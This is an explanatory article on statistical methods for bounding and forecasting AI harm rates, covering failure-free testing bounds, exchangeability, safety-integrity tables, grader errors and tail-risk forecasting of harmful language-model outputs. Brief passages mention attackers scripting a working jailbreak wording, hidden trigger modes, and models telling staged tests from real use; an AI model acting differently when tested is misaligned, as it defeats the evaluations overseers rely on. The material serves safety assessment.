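# Statistical methods for AI safety claims: which traditions carry over and where they mislead

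## What a statistical safety claim says and what it assumes

A statistical safety claim is a statement that a given system, in a given use, causes a given harm at no more than a stated rate or with no more than a stated probability. Engineers have long made such claims about valves, aircraft parts and reactor components. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make them about language models, the programs behind chat assistants, using mathematics from reliability engineering, Bayesian risk analysis, conformal prediction and robust statistics. Each of these older fields developed its methods for data with certain properties. Data from a language model may lack those properties, because its owner keeps changing the model and some of its users are trying to make it fail.

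Suppose a company draws 30,000 conversations at random from its chat assistant's recent traffic. Graders read every one and find no harmful failures. The assistant will hold 10 million conversations a day. What can the company conclude?

Finding no harm in a random sample of 30,000 conversations, 0.3% of one day's traffic, can rule out a high rate of harm but not a low one. If the assistant did harm in one conversation in a million, there would be about ten harmful conversations a day, and a sample of this size would still contain none about 97% of the time. If it did harm in one conversation in a hundred, a clean sample would be practically impossible. The usual 95% upper bound on the rate is about one in 10,000, which at this volume still allows a thousand harmful conversations a day. The bound applies only to that day's conversations, with that version of the assistant and those graders'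 definition of harm. Extending it to next month requires further assumptions.

### The five parts of a claim

Safety engineers usually make their claims within a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. "The assistant is safe" hardly qualifies, because nobody could say what observation would make it false. A checkable statistical claim must name the system, the population of uses, the harm, the rate and the confidence level.

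*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example with all five, using hypothetical numbers. A company has a language model that answers customers' questions about their bills. It will accept version v of the service, for its own customers, only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a failure of severity 3 or higher in one billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%.

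"Version v" refers to the whole system. Zhao includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the standing instructions, the documents the model can look up, the filters, and the rules that route a request to one model or another. If the company installs a new filter, it has a system that nobody has tested yet.

The customers and their disputes make up the population of uses. What matters about them is how often each kind of request turns up, and reliability engineers call this distribution the operational profile: say, 30% homework questions, 20% recipes, 0.1% questions about drug doses for infants, and so on. The failure rate, meaning the probability that one use of the system ends in the harm in question, depends on the profile as much as on the software. In the simplest setting Zhao writes it as a sum,

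$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,F(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of request $x$ in real use and $F(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on that request and 0 if it does not. (A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so there $F(x)$ becomes the probability of failing on $x$.) Suppose the assistant gets half of the infant-dose questions dangerously wrong and everything else right. Among users who ask such a question in one conversation in 1,000, the failure rate is one in 2,000. Among users who ask it once in 100,000 conversations, the rate is one in 200,000. The weights are the same in both cases.

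The sum also shows why counting bugs is a poor way to measure safety. Zhao cites E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced about once every 5,000 years of use on average. Repairing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 from repairing a single fault that surfaces every five years.

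The claim also depends on how harm is defined and graded. In the billing example, "severity 3 or higher" covers failures such as giving materially wrong advice, disclosing private account details, or telling a customer that a dispute is over when it isn't. The grader, whether a person or another model, can get it wrong when applying that definition. Strictly, the grader noticed no failures in the 30,000 conversations, but may have missed some. Zhao warns that a low average failure probability does not by itself establish safety, which also depends on who is exposed to the harm and what would limit the damage. That warning applies to every method here.

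A failure rate needs a unit, such as a conversation or a reply. If one reply in a twenty-reply conversation is harmful, the rate is one failure per conversation but one in twenty per reply, so a developer can make a system look better just by changing the unit. Most of the calculations for the chat assistant use rates per conversation.

Confidence is the part that people most often misread. A 95% upper confidence bound is calculated from the data using a method whose result would exceed the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. In the billing example, Zhao imagines a test that yields a best estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The bound is above the 2.5% requirement even though the estimate is below it, so the company should not accept the service on this evidence. The test also doesn't show that the true rate is above 2.5%, and more testing might settle the question either way.

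### Draws from an urn of unknown composition

Using 30,000 past conversations to draw conclusions about future ones requires an assumption about how they are related. The standard assumption is that the observations are independent and identically distributed. This means that they all come from one distribution, and that learning some of them leaves the probabilities for the rest unchanged, as with tosses of a coin whose bias is already known. Exchangeability is a weaker and more useful condition. Observations are exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same when someone shuffles their order, so that "clean, then harmful" is as probable as "harmful, then clean".

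Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, show the difference with two urns. Urn A holds a share $\theta_A$ of black balls and urn B a share $\theta_B$. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn, doesn't reveal which one it is, and then draws balls from it, putting each ball back. The probability of black followed by white is

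$$\tfrac12\theta_A(1-\theta_A)+\tfrac12\theta_B(1-\theta_B),$$

and the probability of white followed by black is the same expression, so the draws are exchangeable. Now put in numbers: 90% black balls in A, 10% in B. Black-then-white has probability 0.09. But each single draw is black with probability one half, so if the draws were independent the figure would have to be 0.25. They are not independent. A first black ball suggests that the urn is A, and it lifts the probability that the second ball is black from 0.5 to 0.82.

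The balls don't affect one another. The draws are dependent only because the observer can learn about the urn's composition from each one, and without that dependence testing would be pointless. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) shows in one line of algebra that an observer who treats the draws as independent makes the same forecast for the next draw after a thousand observations as before the first. The chat assistant's failure rate corresponds to the urn's composition. Only someone who already knew that rate could treat the graded conversations as independent, because for anyone else each clean conversation makes a low rate slightly more credible.

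The urns also illustrate prior and posterior probabilities, which an observer assigns to hypotheses before and after considering the data. The prior probability of urn A is 0.5, and the posterior after one black ball is 0.9.

In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that this picture is completely general for yes-or-no observations in a sequence that could go on without end. If the sequence is exchangeable, the probability of any particular run of $n$ results containing $s$ failures has the form

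$$\int \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,dF(\theta),$$

which is what one would get by first picking a failure rate $\theta$ from a distribution $F$ and then letting each case fail independently at that rate. The distribution $F$ is the prior. Fortini and Petrone caution against taking the story literally. Nobody picks the contents of a real urn from a distribution. The contents are what they are, and $F$ describes the observer's information about them.

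Safety arguments get confused when they mix aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, illustrates the difference with a coin in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. Before the toss, the probability of heads expresses chance. Spiegelhalter then tosses the coin, peeks at it, covers it and asks for the probability again. Most people still answer "50–50", but the outcome is now fixed and they just don't know it. For a given version of the assistant and a given profile of uses, the failure rate is like the covered coin, fixed but unknown. Which of tomorrow's conversations will go wrong is more like the coin before the toss. Testing more conversations reduces ignorance about the rate, but not the random variation in the number of failures. An assistant with a known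 failure rate of one in a million would still do harm four times on some days and fifteen times on others.

The line between aleatory uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) is not perfectly sharp. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, remarks that calling something aleatory is often a choice about what not to predict. Someone who knew enough about the model might foresee exactly which requests it would fail on, and what looked like chance would then have been ignorance.

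### The four traditions

Reliability engineering estimates how often an item will fail under stated conditions of use. The result is a failure rate per use or per hour, normally with an upper confidence bound. The field began with hardware, where parts vary and wear out. Software does not wear out, and a fault in a frozen, deterministic program causes a failure every time an input triggers it, so engineers modeled the inputs as random instead. John Musa's 1993 work on operational profiles is an example of this approach.

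Bayesian risk analysis estimates how probable an accident is given everything the analyst knows, and test results may be a small part of that. It treats probability as a measure of someone's partial belief, a view that de Finetti and Frank Ramsey developed separately in the 1920s and 1930s. The nuclear industry made this kind of analysis routine because serious reactor accidents are too rare to estimate their rate by counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) covers the estimating step. The result is a probability distribution for the accident rate, which supports statements such as "the probability that the rate is below one in 100,000 is 90%". A confidence bound does not support that statement, though people often read it as if it did.

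Conformal prediction makes a claim about the next case rather than the long-run rate. Dobriban traces the idea to work on tolerance regions by Wilks and Wald in the early 1940s, and Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the modern version from the late 1990s. The method compares an existing model's output on the new case with its results on held-back cases. It returns either a set of possible answers or a cut-off score above which an assistant should decline to reply, along with a limit on how often the next case will fall outside.

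In robust statistics, the analyst assumes that some of the data may be bad and works out how far a small share of wrong or hostile records can move the conclusion. John Tukey, Peter Huber and others built the field from about 1960, after noticing that a few extreme observations can badly distort standard estimates. One mistyped number can change an average by any amount, but it barely moves the median. Robust methods produce an estimate with a limit on its error, and the limit depends on the share of the data that might be contaminated.

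### Valves and language models

At least in their basic versions, these methods need three assumptions to support claims about future results from past ones: test cases and future cases are exchangeable, the system in use is unchanged since it was tested, and nobody chooses the data to defeat the method.

For a batch of valves all of this is close to common sense. A factory casts 10,000 valves in a week, and an inspector pulls out 300 at random and finds that none of them sticks. The other 9,700 came from the same moulds and the same metal, and any of them might just as well have ended up on the test rig. A valve on a shelf stays the valve it was, apart from slow corrosion that engineers know how to allow for. Water does not go looking for the weak valve. (A supplier might want to hide the weak ones, which is why the inspector does the picking.)

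For the chat assistant, the random draw makes the 30,000 graded conversations exchangeable with the rest of the recent traffic, but not with next month's. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) says that measurements of the past can inform forecasts if the future is exchangeable with the past. That may be nearly true of tomorrow's traffic. But the company may later open the assistant to schools or launch it in a new language, or users may discover that it is good at something nobody had tried. Failures can also cluster, since a single faulty document in the assistant's library can spoil thousands of answers in one afternoon. And if the company stages its tests instead of drawing them from real traffic, the model may be able to distinguish a test from a real user.

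The assumption that the system stays fixed is harder to defend. Lee and colleagues contrast aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with AI systems, which keep changing through further training, fresh data and access to new tools. The company selling the assistant often does not control these changes, because it rents the model from another firm, which may update it without notice. Each update may well improve the system, but the evidence still concerns the old version.

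Some people want the harmful output and will work to get it. Zhao observes that attackers can choose their inputs in response to the defences, so the risk they pose need not follow the pattern of ordinary use. At the earlier rate of one in a million, or ten harmful conversations a day, one user who finds a wording that works and sends it a thousand times by script would multiply that day's total by about a hundred. No random sample of earlier traffic could have revealed this in advance. Spiegelhalter sometimes performs the coin demonstration with a two-headed coin, to show the audience that their first "50–50" relied on trusting the person tossing it. A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic similarly relies on trusting users not to seek out failures.

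A changed system and a hostile user can both make exchangeability fail, but they call for different remedies. When traffic drifts, the company can draw a new sample or give more weight to the kinds of request that have become common, and the drift won't change in response. But hostile users who run into a new filter will work out roughly what it blocks and try something else.

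## Bounding a failure rate by testing

Suppose for now that the chat assistant doesn't change, that next month's users resemble last month's, and that nobody is trying to make it fail. We can then derive an upper limit on the failure rate from the 30,000 clean conversations.

If one conversation ends in harm with probability $p$, it is clean with probability $1-p$, and a random sample of $n$ conversations is entirely clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The higher $p$ is, the more surprising a clean sample becomes. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of turning up:

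$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6. At 95%, the 30,000 clean conversations give an upper bound of one harmful conversation in 10,000, which is 1,000 a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but this test can't show it. To get the bound down to one a day, graders would have to read 30 million conversations, three days of traffic, and find no harmful ones.

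A test that turns up failures can still yield a bound, though a weaker one. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the failure rate at which a result this good or better would have a 5% chance. One failure in the 30,000 conversations would raise the bound from one in 10,000 to about one in 6,300. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the test lengths needed to show, with 90% confidence, that a simulated four-legged robot's control program fails in fewer than 5% of episodes. The test needs 45 episodes if there are no failures, 77 if there is one, and 132 if there are three.

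Requiring zero failures can reject good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of one in 100,000, ten times better than the bound, would still produce at least one failure in 30,000 conversations about a quarter of the time. The company may then be tempted to keep drawing new samples until one has no failures, and to report only that one. If it does, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. An assistant with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

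Public safety tests are mostly much smaller than 30,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to eight collections of prompts that researchers use to provoke harmful answers. A model that did harm on one such prompt in 1,000 would get through the 313 prompts of one collection, StrongREJECT, without a single failure 73% of the time. Cutting that chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts, and cutting it to 1% takes 4,603. The largest of the eight has 2,100. For a rate of one in 100 the collections do better, since 299 prompts suffice and seven of the eight have that many. (The bound covers only prompts like those in the collection, which may not resemble what real users type.)

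### From 4,603 demands to a billion hours

Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic. At Sizewell B, a British power station, the computer-based system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions on which it has to act. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure, and engineers put the final version through 5,000 simulated demands. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) cites the case as proof that statistical testing can settle whether a system meets a real safety requirement. The requirement was modest because a separate hard-wired system backed up the software.

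The test lengths in Annex D of IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, also come from this formula. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a tenfold range of failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints the annex's table of how much failure-free history existing software needs at each level. Each figure is 3 or 4.6 divided by the lowest failure rate in that level's range.

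| Level | Failure rate per demand | Clean demands (95% / 99%) | Failure rate per hour | Clean hours (95% / 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 | 300 / 460 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 / 4,600 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million / 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 / 46,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million / 460 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 / 460,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion / 4.6 billion |

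(The reprint has 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99%. That must be a misprint for 4.6 million, since it would mean that higher confidence takes less testing.)

By this table, the chat assistant's 30,000 clean conversations would match the SIL 3 entry at 95% confidence. Claiming SIL 3 on that basis would be a mistake, because the table gives the length of a test but doesn't show whether the test was fair. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, also describe the annex as "sparse and sometimes misleading".

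The test in the bottom right-hand corner of the table is infeasible. Aviation rules require that catastrophic failures of an aircraft system occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have roughly a one-in-ten chance over 30 years of at least one such failure in just one of the many systems on board.

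In the same year two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for a single failure would take 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Repairing each fault as it appeared did not bring the target within reach either. The one exception they found was a system that handles one input a month and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, which would need only 16 days of testing. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would be no faster than running them normally.

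Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian calculation, and attributed it to a "paucity of evidence" that better mathematics could not fix. They argued that each claim requires a certain amount of failure-free testing, and that anyone can calculate that amount and see whether they can do it. Later readers often credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set one in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*.

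A chat assistant is faster to test than a flight computer, because a company can run thousands of copies at once and each conversation ends within minutes. Even so, bounding the rate of harmful conversations at one in a billion would require grading 3 billion conversations and finding none harmful. That is 300 days of the assistant's entire traffic.

Rarer harms take more testing to bound, as road deaths show. Human drivers in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) reports a calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock that a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. That distance is 3 divided by the human rate, and a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to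 cover it. RAND counts 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would take only about 3.9 million miles without one. A developer could therefore have good evidence about injuries within months but almost none about deaths.

### Missed failures and repeated prompts

All these figures assume that somebody notices every failure. *Statistical Assessment of SW* (Ladkin, 2015), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, lists perfect failure detection among the assumptions behind any such claim. This assumption is easy to meet for a reactor shutdown system, because the rods either drop or they don't, but harder to meet for medical advice, because someone has to judge whether a paragraph is dangerous.

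Suppose the grader catches a share $s$ of the harmful conversations. The probability that a conversation is harmful and the grader flags it is then $sp$, and the same algebra gives

$$(1-sp)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{sn}.$$

A grader that catches half the failures doubles the bound, from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000, or 2,000 harmful conversations a day.

The company has to measure $s$, which it can do by adding conversations it knows to be harmful to those the grader reviews. If the grader catches 10 out of 20, the best estimate is a half, but with so few cases the true share could be as low as 30%. Using 30% to be safe moves the bound to about one in 3,000, and the confidence drops to 90% because each of the two steps has a 5% chance of going wrong. The planted cases may also be easier to spot than real ones. If the grader never catches a certain kind of harm,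 no number of clean conversations can limit how often that harm might occur.

This problem becomes relatively more important as computing power grows. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that engineers could simulate far more tests than before, and that the main doubt had moved to the test equipment and the "oracle", whatever decides whether an output is correct. A company that replaces its human readers with a model can grade 30 million conversations instead of 30,000. If the model misses nine in ten failures and the people missed almost none, the bound improves a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold.

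The second correction concerns repetition. Suppose the company had drawn 300 opening prompts from its traffic and sampled 100 answers to each. That also makes 30,000 outputs, but it is much weaker evidence. A prompt that the assistant has handled well 99 times will probably go well the hundredth time too, and the other prompts in its traffic remain untried. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of two answers to the same prompt, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Then $k$ prompts with $m$ answers each are worth about

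$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. The denominator is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the average result. With a correlation of 0.3 it comes to 30.7, so the 30,000 outputs are worth about 980 independent tests. The bound rises to one in 330, which would allow about 31,000 harmful conversations a day. Sampling more answers hardly helps, because even an unlimited number from the same 300 prompts would never be worth more than 1,000 tests. A thousand different prompts, answered once each, would be worth as much.

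An analyst cannot estimate the correlation from a clean test, because it contains no failures to compare. The correlation depends on the kind of fault. For the assistant that gets half of all infant-dose questions wrong and everything else right, it is about 0.5, and the bound is one in 200. (The formula is only approximate for a count of zero, but an exact calculation gives the same answer here.) If a fault occurs every time a certain prompt appears, the correlation is 1 and the 30,000 outputs count as 300. Without evidence about the correlation, 300 is the safe number to use. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, recommends that evaluators report how much results vary between runs of the same task. An analyst could estimate the correlation from those figures.

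Published results are often hard to correct in this way. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines selected zero or near-zero results from AI developers. OpenAI ran a single task repeatedly. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these is a count of independent tests. Where a developer reports 0% with no denominator, the figure could also be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

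### Whether software has a failure rate

Some engineers reject the use of testing to bound a failure rate for software. A conventional program does not wear out or behave at random, so in their view it is either right or wrong and has no failure rate to measure. Daniels and Tudor, who work on safety-critical software in Britain, make this case at length. They dispute the assumption that running a program is a Bernoulli process, which is a series of trials with two possible outcomes and the same probability of success each time, like tosses of one coin.

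They give several examples in which the probability of failure isn't constant. One involves state, which is what a program remembers from earlier runs. If a program adds one to a counter on each run and the counter can't hold more than 65,535, the program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another involves the environment. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. Programs may also contain hidden modes. Microsoft's Excel 97 included a flight simulator that opened after a particular sequence of keystrokes, and an attacker could hide something harmful behind a trigger that no tester would find. They also argue that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that one copy will run for a million hours.

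Defenders of failure rates appeal to the operational profile. They argue that a program's inputs are random even though the program itself is not, because nobody knows when an input that makes it fail will next occur. Butler and Finelli, whom Daniels and Tudor cite for support on very low rates, describe software this way.

In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies to each example. He says an engineer must first define a trial, with a known starting state, an input and an outcome. His own example is a reactor shutdown device that wipes its memory before each demand, so no counter can build up across trials. In the leap-year example, the date is an input, and four years without a 29 February are not a fair sample of the dates the program will have to handle. Littlewood and Strigini call that a textbook sampling mistake. Failures from hidden modes count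 towards the failure rate like any others if the inputs that trigger them occur by chance. Ladkin concedes that the Bernoulli model runs into difficulty when they don't, as when somebody chooses the timing.

Ladkin and his allies are right that a deterministic program can, in principle, have a well-defined failure rate, provided that its inputs arrive at random and each trial starts afresh. But Daniels and Tudor list some natural ways to get this wrong, and one of Ladkin's own examples supports their case by showing that engineers can be unaware of an input and therefore unable to sample it. Experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals in the North Sea and sent a ship through the area, and its radar stopped working. The manufacturer told them that the radar did not use satellite navigation, but one small component inside it did.

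Daniels and Tudor instead prefer mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, together with strict development standards. They point to nearly 30 years in which no airliner in passenger service was lost because software built to the aviation standard DO-178B or its successor failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is itself a loose statistical argument. The record is also of limited help in judging a new system.

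For a chat assistant, a conversation is a natural trial because each new one starts from the same blank state. This stops being true once the assistant remembers users between conversations or works on files it left from earlier sessions. How long such a system runs also matters. Ladkin sees no relevant difference between a million trials of one copy and one trial each of a million copies. That is right for a device that resets itself, but an agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks by using tools, may build on its earlier steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) shows that clean tests limit the risk of a longer campaign only if the analyst also models how much each failed attempt sets the agent back.

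The original objection's premise does not hold for language models, because they normally choose each word by a weighted random draw. Turning off the random draw does not make them fully repeatable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) set this randomness to zero wherever a model allowed it, but results could still vary between runs because of factors such as rounding in the arithmetic and how many other requests the server was processing.

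The failure-free bound still holds when a model's outputs are random, because the analyst can treat the random draw as one more input. But a single test is less informative. A deterministic program that passes on some input will pass on it again until the program or its state changes. If a model fails on a certain prompt one time in 100, a single trial will miss the failure 99 times out of 100, while a user who asks for a hundred answers has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

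### Measuring and certifying AI systems

Rabanser and colleagues measured how dependable agents are, as distinct from how capable. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time. They then calculated twelve metrics in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety.

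The metric for consistent outcomes illustrates the approach. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its attempts at a task, it scores $(2\hat p-1)^2$ on that task. Five successes score 1 and so do five failures, because both are perfectly consistent. Four successes out of five score 0.36. (With only five runs the metric is generous, since an agent whose success depended on a coin toss would average 0.2.)

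Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks, although accuracy rose a good deal. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Most handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when someone rephrased the request. The newer models were better at judging how likely they were to have succeeded and broke fewer rules.

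Grading errors had affected the results as well. The customer-service set originally had 50 tasks, and earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the key. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, accuracy rose for every agent. Nearly all the predictability scores rose too, because agents that were confident and right had been losing marks for overconfidence.

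These metrics measure everyday unreliability, and the design is too small to put a tight bound on the rate of rare disasters. Five clean runs of one task rule out only failure rates above 45%. If all five runs were clean on each of the 26 customer-service tasks, the bound would be between 2% and 11%, depending on how strongly runs of the same task are correlated. The overall score excludes safety for a related reason. An average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

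Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, go further and propose issuing certificates. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it applies to. The developer would then test the system from the outside, calculate an upper bound on its failure rate, and receive a certificate if the bound was low enough. The advantage of separating the two steps is that how much risk to accept becomes a public decision instead of something buried in a test report. Their worked example applies the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours to an automatic braking system that must recognise pedestrians. The example is a proof of concept and contains no test data.

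The weak point of Levy and Perl's method is its statistics. The method takes an input such as a photograph, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the highest score that the system gives to any wrong answer on each copy. If those scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the analyst can calculate the probability of an error even when no error occurred. Repeating this for many photographs gives an average, to which Levy and Perl add a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true average. Getting that margin down to one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about $2.3\times10^{18}$ photographs, whereas the failure-free bound would need 4.6 billion trials without a failure.

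The bell curve lets the method estimate probabilities far below $3/n$ for each photograph, but the curve has to fit far out in the tail, where there are no observations. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it often doesn't fit for language models when the alterations are random typing errors, and that the formal guarantee then no longer applies. They find it somewhat reassuring that, in checks against exact counts, the method estimated a model's robustness at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small relative to a robustness of about 94%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure probability of one in a billion.

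## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

The failure-free bound depends only on the number of clean conversations, so it is the same whether the assistant came close to doing harm in many of them or in none. Flood engineers also have to plan for events missing from their records, and they use near misses to estimate how often those events will happen. Suppose a river rises above 5 metres once in 10 years on average and above 6 metres once in 100 years. If each further metre makes a flood ten times rarer, the river will rise above 7 metres once in 1,000 years on average, even if nobody has ever seen it do so.

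Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such extrapolations. Its central result is that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold $u$ approximately follow one family of curves:

$$P(X>u+y \mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. The curve becomes exponential as $\xi$ approaches zero, as in the river example. If $\xi$ is negative, there is a highest possible value. If it is positive, the curve has a heavy tail, so values far beyond the record remain fairly likely. The analyst fits the curve only to observations above the threshold, because data from ordinary days contain little information about floods.

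Engineers apply the same theory to the strength of materials, since a piece breaks at its weakest point, and *Sequential Design for the Efficient Estimation of Offshore Structure Failure Probability* (2025) applies it to the conditions offshore structures must withstand. The usual check is to raise the threshold and see whether the estimate of $\xi$ stabilizes, as *Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis of Lead-Time Compositions* (2026) describes in a study of Airbnb bookings. If the estimate keeps fluctuating, the extrapolation is unsafe.

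### Near misses in a clean test

The heights of floods that stay below the top of a levee can be used to estimate how often a flood will overtop it. A grader's verdict of "no harm" doesn't show how close an output came to causing harm, so 30,000 such verdicts provide nothing to extrapolate from.

But each query to a language model has an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the harmful behaviour ($F(x)$ in the earlier formula for the failure rate). This probability can be far from zero for queries that look safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the prompts, but 10,000 sampled answers per prompt included at least one harmful answer for 74% of them.

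Evaluators can calculate the probability of one exact wording of an answer without sampling. The model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, even if it is one in a billion.

### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned this into a forecasting method. They convert each query's elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

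$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which rises without limit as $p$ approaches 1. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ is a straight line, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$. This is the exponential case of the curve above. They fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to find the score that only one query in $n$ would exceed:

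$$Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

As a two-point illustration, suppose a company tests 1,000 queries. The query at the top 1% has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harm, and the one at the top 0.1% has a one-in-10,000 chance. A straight line on this scale means that every tenfold step in rarity divides $-\log p$ by the same number. In base 10, $-\log p$ falls from 6 to 4 here, a factor of 1.5. Two more steps reduce it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%. For the worst of 10 million, it is 16%.

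The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the second probability had been one in 100,000, the exponent would have shrunk by a factor of only 1.2 per step, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.03%, a fiftieth of the original forecast.

Jones and colleagues derive three measures of risk from the line. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries, as in the example. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%, and so counts queries that fail routinely. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every query once:

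$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The line also implies an average failure rate. If the chat assistant's traffic followed the example's line, with one query per conversation, the rate would be about 1.3 in a million, or 13 harmful conversations a day. A random sample of 30,000 would contain no failures 96% of the time, so the company's test result is consistent with this rate. The estimate is far more informative than the upper bound of 1,000 a day that the failure-free test gives. But about 90% of those 13 would come from queries rarer than one in 1,000, where the company has fitted no data and is assuming the line stays straight.

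### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their underlying base models. They had another model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, and calculated the probability that each query would produce one particular harmful sentence. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared the forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

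The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time. The log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

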